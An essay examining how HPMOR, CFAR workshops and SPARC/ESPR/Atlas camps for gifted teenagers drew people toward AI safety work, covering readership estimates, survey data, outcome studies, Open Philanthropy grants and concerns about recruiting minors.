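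The characters also take on very large responsibilities. Harry wants to end death. Hermione asks Dumbledore how to become a hero and starts a society for witches who want to be heroines. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for copies to give to olympiad winners, and it was attracted by characters who "viscerally care about humanity" and act on it. A teenager who has read such a long book about them may be more willing to consider a career preventing a catastrophe.

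Much of the plot is about dangerous knowledge, though not about AI. In the book's history, destructive magic spread so widely that civilisation became unstable, and the wizard Merlin cast a spell to stop people from learning the most powerful magic from books. Harry and his teacher, Professor Quirrell, discuss nuclear weapons and the need for scientists to keep some discoveries secret. Near the end, Harry takes a magical vow not to destroy the world. The story contains much of Yudkowsky's worry about AI, with spells in place of machines. At least one fan noticed the overlap early and disliked it, complaining that the Sorting Hat's speech about being self-aware was really about machine consciousness, the subject of the author's day job.

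Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens. According to *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, an article in Bloomberg Businessweek, she felt out of place at her suburban high school, loved the book, and looked for Yudkowsky's other writing, where she found his arguments about hostile AI. Her case shows that a reader could get from the novel to those arguments without any organisation approaching her, but it can't show how many others did the same.

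### Readers and referrals

HPMOR was extremely popular for fan fiction. It had more than 3,000 reviews after two months and over 5,000 by July 2010. According to Yudkowsky, by the start of 2014 it was the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on the main fan fiction site. The audiobook's producer said in the talk *What is Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* that it was also the most followed. Fan groups met at many universities, and the Reddit forum had 6,000 subscribers. When the serial ended, fans held more than 20 parties on four continents, and the coordinator had put hundreds of fans in touch with each other.

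None of these figures is a count of readers. Anyone could leave a review on every chapter, and Yudkowsky asked for reviews. In April 2010 he offered to reveal the entire plot to anybody who guessed what the last line of chapter 9 meant, and about 500 reviews arrived within a week. He also reported at least 15 million page views by early 2014, on a site that was no longer the main one. If reading everything published by then took about 100 page views, that would be 150,000 complete readings. The number of people who finished would be lower, because some read it several times and many gave up partway. Readers on other sites would raise it. An estimate of around 100,000 seems reasonable, but it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

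LessWrong's community surveys give a better idea of how many readers went on to join the forum. In *2011 Survey Results*, 196 of the 1,090 respondents (18%) said that HPMOR had brought them there. A year later, 262 people (22%) said the same.

| How people found LessWrong | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias | 302 (27.7%) | 265 (22.4%) |
| Link on another blog | 259 (23.8%) | 23.5% |
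| HPMOR | 196 (18.0%) | 262 (22.1%) |
| A friend | 121 (11.1%) | 147 (12.4%) |

Most readers from the Overcoming Bias days were there before the novel existed, so they couldn't have come through it. Among the remaining readers, HPMOR's share rose from 25% in 2011 to 28% in 2012. By the 2012 survey, within three years of its first chapter, HPMOR was bringing in more people than friends were and nearly as many as all other blogs combined.

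The number of HPMOR readers on LessWrong overstates how many people the book brought there. In the same survey in 2012, 849 respondents had read at least part of it, more than three times as many as said it had brought them to the forum. At least two thirds of these readers had therefore come some other way, and many of them presumably picked up the book because people on LessWrong were talking about it.

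A referral to LessWrong also did not mean that a career in AI safety would follow. In the 2012 survey, only 13.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Engineered pandemics and environmental collapse each got more votes. People can think a pandemic more likely and still want to work on AI, but most members evidently had not adopted Yudkowsky's main concern.

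In other respects, the forum's members were much like the people Muehlhauser hoped to reach. Their average age was under 28, about 40% were students, and nearly half gave computing or mathematics as their profession, though only 39 respondents gave AI. These figures cover the whole forum, and HPMOR's recruits may have differed somewhat. For instance, about 14% of the recruits were women, compared with 10% of all respondents. The surveys also covered only people who were active enough to notice them and willing to fill them in, so they excluded readers who looked at LessWrong once and left, or who went straight from the novel to a computer science degree.

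### The critics

Yudkowsky wrote in the book's preface, "All science mentioned is real science". The reviewer su3su2u1, who had taught undergraduates and knew a good deal of physics, gave the novel one and a half stars out of five, partly because so many of its scientific references were wrong.

The review's most detailed example is Harry's outburst when Professor McGonagall turns into a cat. He says this violates conservation of energy, which would destroy "unitarity" and allow signals to travel faster than light. Unitarity is the rule in quantum mechanics that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must keep adding up to one. As su3su2u1 points out, unitarity doesn't depend on conservation of energy. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics stay the same over time. If they changed, probabilities could still add up to one while energy was not conserved. Harry also had reason to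 object earlier, because McGonagall had just levitated his father, which breaks the same law.

The reviewer thought a better scene would have had Harry invent a perpetual motion machine. Two carts would hang over a pulley, and a shape-changer would ride down as an elephant and up as a man, keeping the pulley turning forever. Most readers could follow this explanation of what is wrong with free energy, whereas Harry's outburst only shows them that he knows some technical terms.

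su3su2u1 also thought that Harry's method was bad science, since he mostly looks at a thing, thinks hard and knows the answer. The Wingardium Leviosa scene is a partial counterexample, because there he thinks hard and finds out that he is wrong, though he still doesn't run an experiment. The review is not entirely hostile. It praises the action scenes, some clever reworkings of Rowling's plot and a decent explanation of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of putting other people's behaviour down to their character when their circumstances explain it better. It even says that a reader who looked up every reference would learn a lot.

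In his preface, Yudkowsky answers some of this by warning that not everything Harry does is "a lesson in wisdom" and that the darker characters may give bad advice. This is a reasonable defence of Harry's arrogance, but it doesn't cover the physics. su3su2u1 also replied that if Yudkowsky sometimes makes Harry wrong on purpose and sometimes speaks through the villain, a beginner can't tell which lessons to keep.

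Harry is probably the most common reason readers give up on the book. In the comments on Gretta's interview, a fan who recommends the book to friends wrote that many of them find Harry off-putting because he lectures and seems to be right about everything. The fan argued that Harry makes plenty of mistakes, but that the early chapters don't draw attention to them and these readers quit before the mistakes matter. Another commenter thought the mistakes hardly matter even later. For example, McGonagall restricts Harry's time-travel device after he misuses it, but Quirrell turns out to have one too. Yudkowsky said in the interview that he had tried to balance Harry by making the people around him stronger. Hermione beats him in every class except broomstick riding, and Quirrell is an older, wiser and more evil version of him.

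Critics disagree about the plot as well. Alexander Wales, who writes fiction in the same style, argued that the main story doesn't begin until late in the book. WSCFriedman replied in an essay that the book has one clear plot from nearly the beginning and that Wales had misread its structure, according to Askwho Casts AI's summary in *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie*.

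Fan fiction readers had their own complaint, that Yudkowsky had not read all of Rowling's books. He had read the first three, started the fourth, and relied on the films, other fan fiction and a wiki for the rest. To some fans this showed contempt for the material and made the story look like an advertisement for his institute. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky distinguishes reading a book to learn what you need from reading it to show respect, and says only the first is necessary for writing well. HPMOR's popularity supports that claim, but these fans had objected to the lack of respect.

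HPMOR's value for recruitment depends on which readers abandoned it. In the preface, Yudkowsky told anyone who still disliked the story after chapter 10 to give up, and Joseph said that it "very much appeals to smart outsiders", so the people who stayed were already a selected group. The scientific mistakes are more of a problem, because the mathematicians and scientists whom the institute most wanted were also the most likely to notice them. The mistakes didn't put off the olympiad medallist, but Yudkowsky acknowledged in the closing HPMOR note that his fiction had hurt as well as helped the public image of the projects he worked on.

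## 2012 to 2016: CFAR workshops without a stated cause

Guests at a CFAR workshop spent several days in the same building as people who knew the Singularity Institute well, whereas someone could read all of HPMOR without speaking to anyone from the institute.

CFAR grew out of the institute's 2011 camps, the Minicamp and the Rationality Boot Camp. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, a few people registered a nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation in July 2011, during the Boot Camp. One of CFAR's founders later explained that tax-exempt status takes a long time to get, so they registered the nonprofit in case somebody launched a rationality organisation. The project held three more minicamps in the summer of 2012, and that July the Feynman Foundation became the Center for Applied Rationality. Salamon, one of its four founders, had worked at the institute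 since 2008.

Workshop fees paid for a good part of CFAR's work. CFAR held seven workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015, which at 25 guests each comes to about 500 people. According to its fundraising appeal *Why CFAR* (December 2013), the workshops made a surplus, but CFAR couldn't hold enough of them to cover its core costs. Donors had promised to match up to $150,000 in gifts that winter. One of these donors, Ben Hoffman, had attended a workshop that November. He wrote in *CFAR* (2013) that the appeal had raised less than $10,000 after almost a month, though it picked up once CFAR made its case on LessWrong.

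Money remained short until July 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, more than CFAR had spent in all of 2015. Open Philanthropy acknowledged risks in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*. It thought CFAR's management was below its usual standard and hoped the money would help to fix that.

### What CFAR told the public and its supporters

In its 2013 appeal, CFAR said its long-term goal was to "create people who can and will solve important problems", whatever those turned out to be. It wanted a community of competent people who had accurate beliefs and wanted to do good. Critch similarly asks in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* whether people could do more for the world by learning about biases such as scope insensitivity. Neither statement of purpose mentions AI, and both describe a cause-neutral organisation, one not committed to any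 particular problem.

Other accounts give AI as the reason for starting. A January 2016 New York Times article, quoted by Rice and Naik, says Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. It says Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to overcome that problem. This is a journalist's summary, published years later. But Salamon's own announcement of the 2011 Minicamp called it a camp on "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk" (existential risks are dangers that could end humanity). When she announced the three camps of 2012, the title was only "Rationality and Awesomeness". Both announcements appeared on LessWrong, so a different audience can't explain the change, though the later camps may have had less material about risk.

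Hoffman's post is better evidence of what CFAR told supporters. He had complained that the November workshop neglected the skills needed to form accurate beliefs, and Salamon got in touch to discuss it. He came away understanding that teaching was only part of CFAR's mission, and that another part was to introduce people who might be interested in rationality to the community concerned with existential risk and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He published this on his blog, so it was public.

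Hoffman also gave a good example of why someone worried about existential risk might want to learn to reason better. Salamon had shared a small web program that turned guesses about the yearly chance of various events, such as nuclear war, into a chance that humanity would survive. For one event, Hoffman's gut feeling was 2% a year, 5% a decade and 6% a century. If the yearly risk stays at 2%, the other two figures should be much higher:

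over a decade: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

over a century: 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

He didn't know which of his guesses to trust. In return for his pledge to match donations, CFAR agreed to do more research on such skills, including a randomised trial of one technique, if enough other people donated.

A commenter on the 2013 appeal called CFAR "the ultimate hedge" for MIRI, because if MIRI's mission was a mistake, CFAR would have trained the people who noticed. This is a good reason for a supporter of AI safety to pay for cause-neutral teaching, but the hedge works only if the pupils are free to conclude that AI is not the most important problem. Someone replying for CFAR said the main way to achieve this was to bring in good thinkers with a wide range of views and backgrounds, and that doing so was a priority.

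By 2016, Open Philanthropy was describing CFAR as "particularly interested in growing the talent pipeline" for work on AI risk. CFAR's staff reviewed that text before publication, so they presumably thought it was fair. That December, CFAR announced a focus on AI safety. One donor then said he had held back some of his money because CFAR seemed to favour certain causes.

CFAR's public aim was probably sincere, since people who expected AI to be the most important problem could still want to train others for whatever problem turned out to matter most. But its statement of purpose was incomplete, because it left out that several of the people behind it already had AI in mind.

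### A standard workshop

Participants paid to attend the workshops, which lasted about four days, but CFAR offered scholarships to people who were trying to do good, and $100,000 of the Open Philanthropy grant was for free or discounted places. CFAR looked for participants with some combination of clear thinking, altruism and competence, and hoped they would learn from each other whatever they lacked. Someone who lacked one of these qualities, such as an able programmer who had never thought much about doing good, was therefore still a useful participant.

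Most guests practised the techniques on a problem with getting work done. When someone asked under the 2013 appeal what CFAR did to encourage altruism, one person answered that conversations at the workshops were "extremely skewed" towards it, and that several guests were working together on ideas from the workshops. CFAR later added email exercises, online meetings and volunteer mentors for the weeks after a workshop.

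One of the simplest techniques is to set a timer for five minutes and spend that time trying to solve a problem that matters to you. Keys, in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, gives this as an example of treating problems as solvable. When it works, it is because people can worry about a problem for months without spending five minutes trying to solve it.

In another technique, the internal simulator, you test a plan by asking yourself how surprised you would be if it failed. For example, if you intend to apply for three jobs by the end of the month, you imagine that the month is over and you have sent no applications. If that would astonish you, the plan is probably sound. Otherwise, you ask yourself what happened. Perhaps your CV was out of date and you were waiting for a free weekend to fix it. You could then decide to update it tonight, and imagine the end of the month again. Hoffman explains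 that the technique applies an idea from the Sequences, that a belief should change what you expect to see.

Goal factoring takes longer and suits larger decisions. A graduate student considering leaving her program would list everything it provides, such as an income, colleagues, a respected title and time to think. She would then look for another way to get each item and imagine having all the substitutes. If she still felt reluctant to leave, the list would be missing something, and she should look for it.

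None of this is about AI, and people can learn it without a retreat. *Retrospective on Teaching Rationality Workshops* describes teaching a version of several CFAR classes to an effective altruism group in Cambridge over a series of afternoons. That format couldn't easily give participants the four days together that a retreat did.

### How a workshop could change a career

In *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, CFAR (2017) described alumni who had gone on to work on AI risk or related causes, and asked them what they would have done otherwise. CFAR chose people with relevant jobs, so the cases can show how a workshop might matter but not how often it did.

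Benya Fallenstein had already worked with MIRI on research when she attended a CFAR workshop in July 2013. MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she couldn't bring herself to leave her PhD programme and didn't know why. Soon after the workshop, she used goal factoring in a conversation with a CFAR staff member, found that the things she dreaded could be fixed, and made plans to join. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, said that he joined in 2014 because of her, and that it would otherwise have taken him at least a couple more years.

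Jessica Taylor was planning to do machine learning research at Google when she attended a workshop in January 2015. She spent much of it thinking about her career, using CFAR's techniques and talking to staff and other guests, and chose MIRI instead. She thought she would probably have ended up there eventually without the workshop, but put the chance that she wouldn't have at between 10% and 50%. Patrick LaVictoire, who attended in 2012, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be good at such estimates. By these figures, CFAR's counterfactual impact was between 0.1 and 0.5 of a MIRI researcher in Taylor's case and about 0.3 in LaVictoire's.

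All three already had some connection to MIRI or its community. The workshops helped them decide, or decide sooner, which is valuable but different from persuading a stranger that AI is dangerous.

The alumni network mattered more for people who were further away. Stephanie Zolayvar was a Google engineer who gave mainly to charities fighting global poverty. After a workshop in 2014, she volunteered at several more, got to know people who worked directly on the causes they cared about, and began to think she could do the same. She moved to the Bay Area and joined Arbital, a start-up building a website for discussing complicated subjects. Arbital's makers hoped it would help reduce existential risk, but Zolayvar worked on software and design, so she doesn't count as an AI safety researcher.

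Hoffman also appears in the case studies. He attributed about 20% of the changes in thinking that led to his later work directly to CFAR, and another 40% to the wider rationalist community, which CFAR had brought him into closer contact with. If he is typical, the community influenced participants more than the classes did.

### The follow-up studies

CFAR's first attempt to measure its effect was also its best designed. For the 2012 minicamps, it admitted 15 applicants at random and kept 17 others as a control group, then surveyed both a year later. Income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. Keys, who worked on CFAR's research, reports that emotional stability and belief in one's own ability to meet challenges did improve. He warns that with so few people and so many questions, one or two such results could be due to chance. A trial this small has a good chance of detecting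 only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful one.

The larger study covered workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. Keys surveyed 196 participants about a week before they came, and 135 of them (69%) answered again about a year later. Their average age was 27. The study had no control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and turning them away for a year. Keys gives the changes in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

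| What guests reported or did | Change after about a year | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | +0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | yes |
| Finding useful new techniques | +0.34 | yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 | yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | +0.19 | no |
| Satisfaction with friendships | +0.11 | no |
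| Income | +0.05 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

Keys trusted the top two results less than the others. The workshops taught that planning for obstacles and making use of emotions are good, so participants may have learned which answers sounded right. If everyone who ignored the second survey had not changed, the true effects would be 69% of those in the table, and satisfaction with work would have risen by 0.25. He thought this too pessimistic. When he followed up with participants from two workshops until 88% had answered, the average improvement was the same as in the full sample.

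The lack of a control group is a harder problem. People may sign up when they feel stuck, and then recover without help. Keys asked five colleagues whether guests tended to arrive at a low point, and their average answer leaned very slightly towards a high point, but they were guessing. He had somewhat better evidence that guests were not steadily improving anyway, since those who answered after a longer gap had not improved more. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a guest's account, calls it impressive that some of the effects matched or exceeded the roughly 0.3 typical of antidepressants. That comparison is unfair, because the antidepressant figure excludes the improvement seen in patients on a placebo, and Keys had no control group whose improvement he could subtract.

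The survey's most disappointing results were on reasoning, which CFAR taught. It tested for four common errors, but too few people answered each question for the results to show much. In one puzzle, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Respondents had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got this right. Afterwards, 43% of a different group did, but the difference could well be chance.

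Keys did not try to measure whether participants had more accurate beliefs or did more good in the world, and he reported nothing about whether they worried more about AI or changed careers because of it. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about recruitment. Participants also reported no clear increase in the number of people they saw or could confide in, which is a little surprising if the social side of the workshops was so important. But a few new friends in the right field could change someone's career without changing that number much.

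CFAR also recruited a comparison group from LessWrong in 2012 but was slow to publish the results. One member of that group said the delay made him trust the later study less. Still, CFAR at least tried to make a comparison. Much later, *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work* audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published results for any comparison group.

### The Future of Life Institute

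CFAR's largest claim to influence in these years concerns the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which it did not run. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risk, especially from AI. Meia Chita-Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Victoria Krakovna and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in March 2014. In January 2015 it brought leading AI researchers and AI safety researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico. The conference led Elon Musk to give $10 million for AI safety research, more than five times what MIRI and Bostrom's institute together spent in 2014.

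All of FLI's founders except Aguirre had attended CFAR events. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn came to the March 2013 workshop. Krakovna had been to one of the 2011 camps, and when she moved to Boston that autumn for her PhD, she looked up people she had met at the camp. In 2013 she and several other Boston rationalists set up a shared house called Citadel, modelled on houses they had seen in California. She met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited the house that autumn. It later became a base for FLI's volunteers, whom she coordinated. They did much of the work of starting the organisation and planning the conference. Other volunteers came from universities and effective altruism groups.

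CFAR quotes Tegmark as saying that "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". He said that seeing so many talented idealists had given him confidence that the founders could succeed. Krakovna guessed that without the rationalist community FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, and that there might have been no conference in January 2015, though some of the founders would most likely have started another project. Jim Babcock, who lived at Citadel, guessed that without CFAR there would have been no such house in 2013.

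Open Philanthropy also concluded that the workshops had played a significant part, but it relied on conversations with CFAR and on Tegmark's comments, so its view adds little independent support. CFAR also seems to deserve only part of the credit. Tallinn was already a donor to the Singularity Institute before CFAR existed, and he, Tegmark and Aguirre had worked together on a conference in 2011. LessWrong meetings had taken place monthly in Boston since 2010. Krakovna's guess was about losing the whole community, of which CFAR was one part.

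Even partial credit for Musk's gift could be worth a lot. If CFAR raised the chance of the gift by, for illustration, 20 percentage points, its share would be $2 million, about twice what it spent in 2015. The figure would be lower if Musk would otherwise have given the money to AI safety anyway.

Krakovna went on to do AI safety research at DeepMind, whose leaders she had met at the Puerto Rico conference. Before 2011 she had not thought much about AI safety, and conversations with her Boston friends led her to take the danger more seriously. She thought she would have been less likely to enter the field without them. Of CFAR's examples, she is the closest to what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2009, a person who came for the rationality and was persuaded about AI later. But CFAR says only that she attended a camp in the summer of 2011, which may have been the Minicamp, and that had existential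 risk in its title.

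## 2012 to 2026: SPARC and other camps for gifted teenagers

The 2012 plan for the first SPARC camp left AI risk out of the classes. SPARC later received part of the grant money that followed the Puerto Rico conference, for which the Future of Life Institute recommended $88,050. SPARC's proposal treated AI safety research as a career for its pupils to consider. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) reprints the proposal, in which Steinhardt argued that AI is more likely to be safe if the next generation of AI researchers is thoughtful and careful about safety.

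### What the organisers wanted

Muehlhauser's June 2012 post *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, which praised HPMOR, also listed SPARC as a way for donors to reduce AI risk, at a cost of roughly $30,000. He wanted young people because they are more open to radical ideas, have no career to protect and, he believed, are better at inventing new mathematics. The camp would have no classes on existential risk, but he expected it to draw its students "toward efficient altruism in general".

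A reader asked why this would work better than Ross and PROMYS, two established mathematics camps. The reply was that those camps teach other things and "don't put these young students into contact with us". The reader still thought it might be better to leave the teaching to camps with experienced teachers and more money, and to approach the students when they were a little older.

Muehlhauser's post mainly shows what the institute hoped to get from the camp, since he was not one of its founders. In *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, Davey (2018) names the five people who were running the camp in 2016 as its founders. CFAR co-organised the camp, and some of the first classes came from CFAR's workshops. One organiser recalled that the rest came from a brainstorm about what the instructors wished they had known in high school.

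After the first camp, Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* listed three teaching aims. Students should learn mathematical tools for large decisions, such as judging how efficient a charity is. They should notice common biases, for instance when choosing a career. They should also practise the habits and social skills needed to join teams working on important problems. The list includes basic machine learning but not AI risk.

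Christiano (2017) connected the camp to AI more directly in his slides, *SPARC*. He wrote that the organisers could identify high-school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. Zhang, the camp's director, told Davey that the official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, including medicine and law.

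A former student gave a blunter account in *SPARC applications are now live*, writing that people around CFAR had started the camp "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA" (effective altruism), though its focus had since widened. This is a participant's account of the founders' aim, but it fits Muehlhauser's post and Steinhardt's proposal fairly well. The founders probably wanted to pass on things they valued in their own lives and also hoped, as they said most plainly when asking for money, that a few students would take up AI safety.

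### Inside a camp

The first camp was scheduled to last eight days, from 6 to 13 August 2012. By the time of Christiano's slides, SPARC had 30 students for 12 days, with 30 hours of class, an average of two and a half hours a day. Labs, activities and a lot of discussion filled the rest. The founders thought conversations after class often mattered more than the classes, so they set aside time for group discussions and one-to-one talks.

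The organisers filled most of the first camp by writing directly to students they wanted. In 2013 they looked for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions, and in 2018 most students were still winners of mathematics or computing olympiads. Selection now seems broader. According to the programme directory Borderless, applicants need no grades, test scores or recommendation letters, and the camp looks for people who are curious, reflective or good at simplifying hard problems. SPARC's 2026 funding application on Manifund, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, mentions that three of about 30 students had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

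Chen's *Things SPARC* describes the early camps from the view of a student who attended in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. Besides technical subjects such as Bayes's theorem, the camps taught posture and expanding one's comfort zone, for which Chen learned to climb trees. Another class taught aversion factoring, which means working out why you avoid something and fixing the cause. A student who never exercises might discover that she dislikes the changing room, not the running, and start running from home.

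Chen thought that about a quarter of the life skills he used regularly came from SPARC. He listed about a dozen things he learned there, including guarding his time, using probabilities and applying game theory to everyday situations. None of them concerned AI. In March 2018 he added a warning that the camp had changed direction substantially since 2015.

AI had become a larger part of the programme by then. Davey counts more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk across the 2016 and 2017 camps. If each class lasted an hour and each camp had 30 hours of classes, that is about a sixth of the teaching. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". But several of the classes were technical, such as Steinhardt's on machine learning and one on optimization by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Those would be as useful for building AI as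 for making it safe.

The 2026 camp lasted about ten days. Its AI classes leaned towards safety, with teachers who had worked at MATS and BlueDot, two organisations that train people for AI safety work. A former trader from the firm Jane Street taught a class on markets, and guests came from Anthropic, Stripe and the hedge fund Citadel. Students at earlier camps built a zip line to carry food between buildings, and an origami dragon that the organisers call the world's largest.

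### Who paid

Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 in May 2016, with $137,000 for that year and $167,000 for 2017. Open Philanthropy thought very highly of several instructors and expected the camp to broaden the horizons of students with extremely high potential. It was especially interested in the chance that students would become more aware of effective altruism and the problems its supporters care about, including risks from advanced AI. The grant also paid half the salary of a logistics manager, so that Christiano, Steinhardt and the others could spend less time on arrangements and more on their own work.

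Open Philanthropy's main concern was that CFAR would manage the new employee, since it had reservations about CFAR's management. It also acknowledged that it could hardly assess the camp's effect, because SPARC was only a few years old and its students were still in high school. Its five planned follow-up questions covered the employee's performance and supervision, what the employee had made possible, how much time the instructors had saved, and corporate fundraising, but not what had happened to the students.

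Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2018 with $560,000 over two years. In explaining the grant, it repeated the hope about effective altruism but no longer mentioned AI. This omission may mean little, since it referred readers to the 2016 page for the full reasoning. It gave a further $700,000 in August 2022. According to the grant text on Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, the funder believed SPARC could encourage students to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI.

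In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave SPARC a $180,000 "exit grant" (*SPARC — General Support*, 2024). SPARC has since become an independent nonprofit. By 2026 it cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run and had $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, but the organisers did not want those firms to be its only sponsors. Their concern was reasonable, because trading firms want to hire the same kind of mathematician as AI safety groups.

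The European camp began in July 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot in Oxford. Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 of its 2016 grant to CFAR for the pilot. CFAR announced it on the EA Forum in *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety*, as one of four programmes "in various ways intended to help with EA/xrisk". In 2017 the camp became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), with places for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy granted $340,000 for the camp that year and expected it to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", according to *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*.

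ESPR later separated from CFAR, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $510,000. The largest grant, $4,715,000 from Open Philanthropy, also covered a London residency for alumni. The team now works from Prague under the name FABRIC. In early 2024, *ASPR & WARP* announced the team's camps in Taipei and Oxford. The team runs the Oxford series jointly with SPARC. ESPR's *FAQ* lists Carina Initiatives as its current funder.

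The most expensive programme of this kind was the Atlas Fellowship. Its founders explained in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* that about 100 students would each receive a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million in March 2022, and the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave another $5 million. FTX collapsed that November. In its second year, Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 and offered the risk from artificial general intelligence as one of several electives, alongside climate change and ending poverty. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million and then $2 million, but by November 2023 the fellowship was shutting down, according to *Atlas Fellowship* on the EA Forum.

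| Programme | Open Philanthropy's grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $304,000, $560,000, $700,000, $180,000 | $1,744,000 |
| EuroSPARC and ESPR | $120,000, $340,000, $510,000, $4,715,000 | $5,685,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000, $1,800,000, $2,000,000 | $8,800,000 |

Together these grants come to about $16.2 million, more than half of it for a programme that lasted about two years.

### What the students did afterwards

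SPARC's fifteen camps, at 30 students each, had about 450 places, a few of them taken by people who, like Chen, came twice. ESPR and its sister camps have almost 400 alumni. The camps describe what their alumni went on to do only in general terms. SPARC mentions "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies", and ESPR mentions composing music, founding startups, researching AI and proving theorems. Neither organization says there how many work on AI safety. Most of ESPR's alumni are still at university or younger, so many of its results could not have appeared yet.

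The individual cases don't show that SPARC drew students into AI safety. The former student who advertised SPARC on LessWrong already read the forum often, and valued meeting people of the same age who thought about the same things. SPARC says in its 2026 application that its students are interested in mechanistic interpretability, a large part of AI safety research that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Students who arrive with this interest may become safety researchers, but the camp did not give them the interest.

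Others changed in ways that had little to do with AI. Chen's account, the most detailed, is about productivity and reflection. Some of SPARC's AI-oriented alumni founded AlphaSheets, which made a programmable spreadsheet for finance. One ESPR alumnus from 2016 joined the camp's staff and researches human behaviour. ESPR also lists two established AI safety researchers, but as instructors rather than former students. Jan Kulveit leads an alignment group in Prague, and Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

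None of these people is a clear case of a teenager who arrived with no interest in AI risk and left on the way to a career in it. Such cases may well exist without being public. A camp has good reasons not to publish the careers of people who attended as minors, and someone who changed direction gradually at university might not think to mention a two-week camp they attended at 16.

Alumni who build AI are hard to classify. By Christiano's argument, a thoughtful engineer who joins OpenAI to make more capable models is a success, because thoughtful people make the technology safer. But that engineer is not an AI safety researcher under the definition used for the other channels. ESPR's phrase "researching AI" could cover both capabilities and safety work, so even an exact count of alumni "researching AI" would not show how many safety researchers the camp produced.

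A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, but it could easily miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of a camp's 30 students become AI safety researchers, as do 2 of 30 near-miss applicants. The camp would then have produced one extra researcher for at most $150,000 in running costs, plus instructors' time that might have gone into research. That would be a good result, but a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. SPARC has taught fewer than half that many students, so a study of them could reliably detect only a much larger effect.

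Without a comparison group, a programme can seem to have influenced people when it only selected those who were already interested. *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work* gives the example of MATS, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have found the field anyway. Something similar is likely true of a teenager who gives up part of the summer for a reasoning camp she read about on LessWrong.

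### Recruiting minors

Most participants are still at school, which raises an objection that does not apply to CFAR's adult workshops. One person who first went to ESPR at 17, and had an extremely good time there, still found outreach to high-school students more ethically questionable than outreach to university students. The writer argued that younger people are more impressionable, particularly when talking to someone they respect, but admitted that this is also true of university students to a lesser degree, so the line is somewhat arbitrary.

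Students' respect for their instructors is unusually strong at these camps. A 16-year-old who has spent years training for olympiads meets former olympiad contestants who are now researchers at Stanford or Berkeley. If one of them tells her that AI could kill everyone, she has little basis for judging the claim except her opinion of the person making it.

The residential setting adds to this. The LessWrong reader wrote about finding a "tribe", and Chen said the peer group mattered more than people realise. For a lonely teenager, the peer group is probably the best thing about the camp, but it also makes disagreeing harder, because she risks losing the first friends who think as she does. Chen says he also became more willing to take unconventional paths, such as more or less dropping out of high school to train for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked out well for him, but many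 parents would want to know beforehand that a camp might do this.

In a discussion of teaching effective altruism in schools, someone who had worked in a school for years objected to a proposal to reach children while their minds were still malleable, and warned that parents react extremely badly to such efforts. ESPR's information for parents covers travel, meeting minors at the airport, and staff trained in first aid and crisis intervention. Its FAQ lists AI as one subject among several, alongside cryptography and game theory. While it was funding ESPR, Open Philanthropy publicly classed the camp as part of its work to grow the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks, but a parent would have had to look up the funder to learn this.

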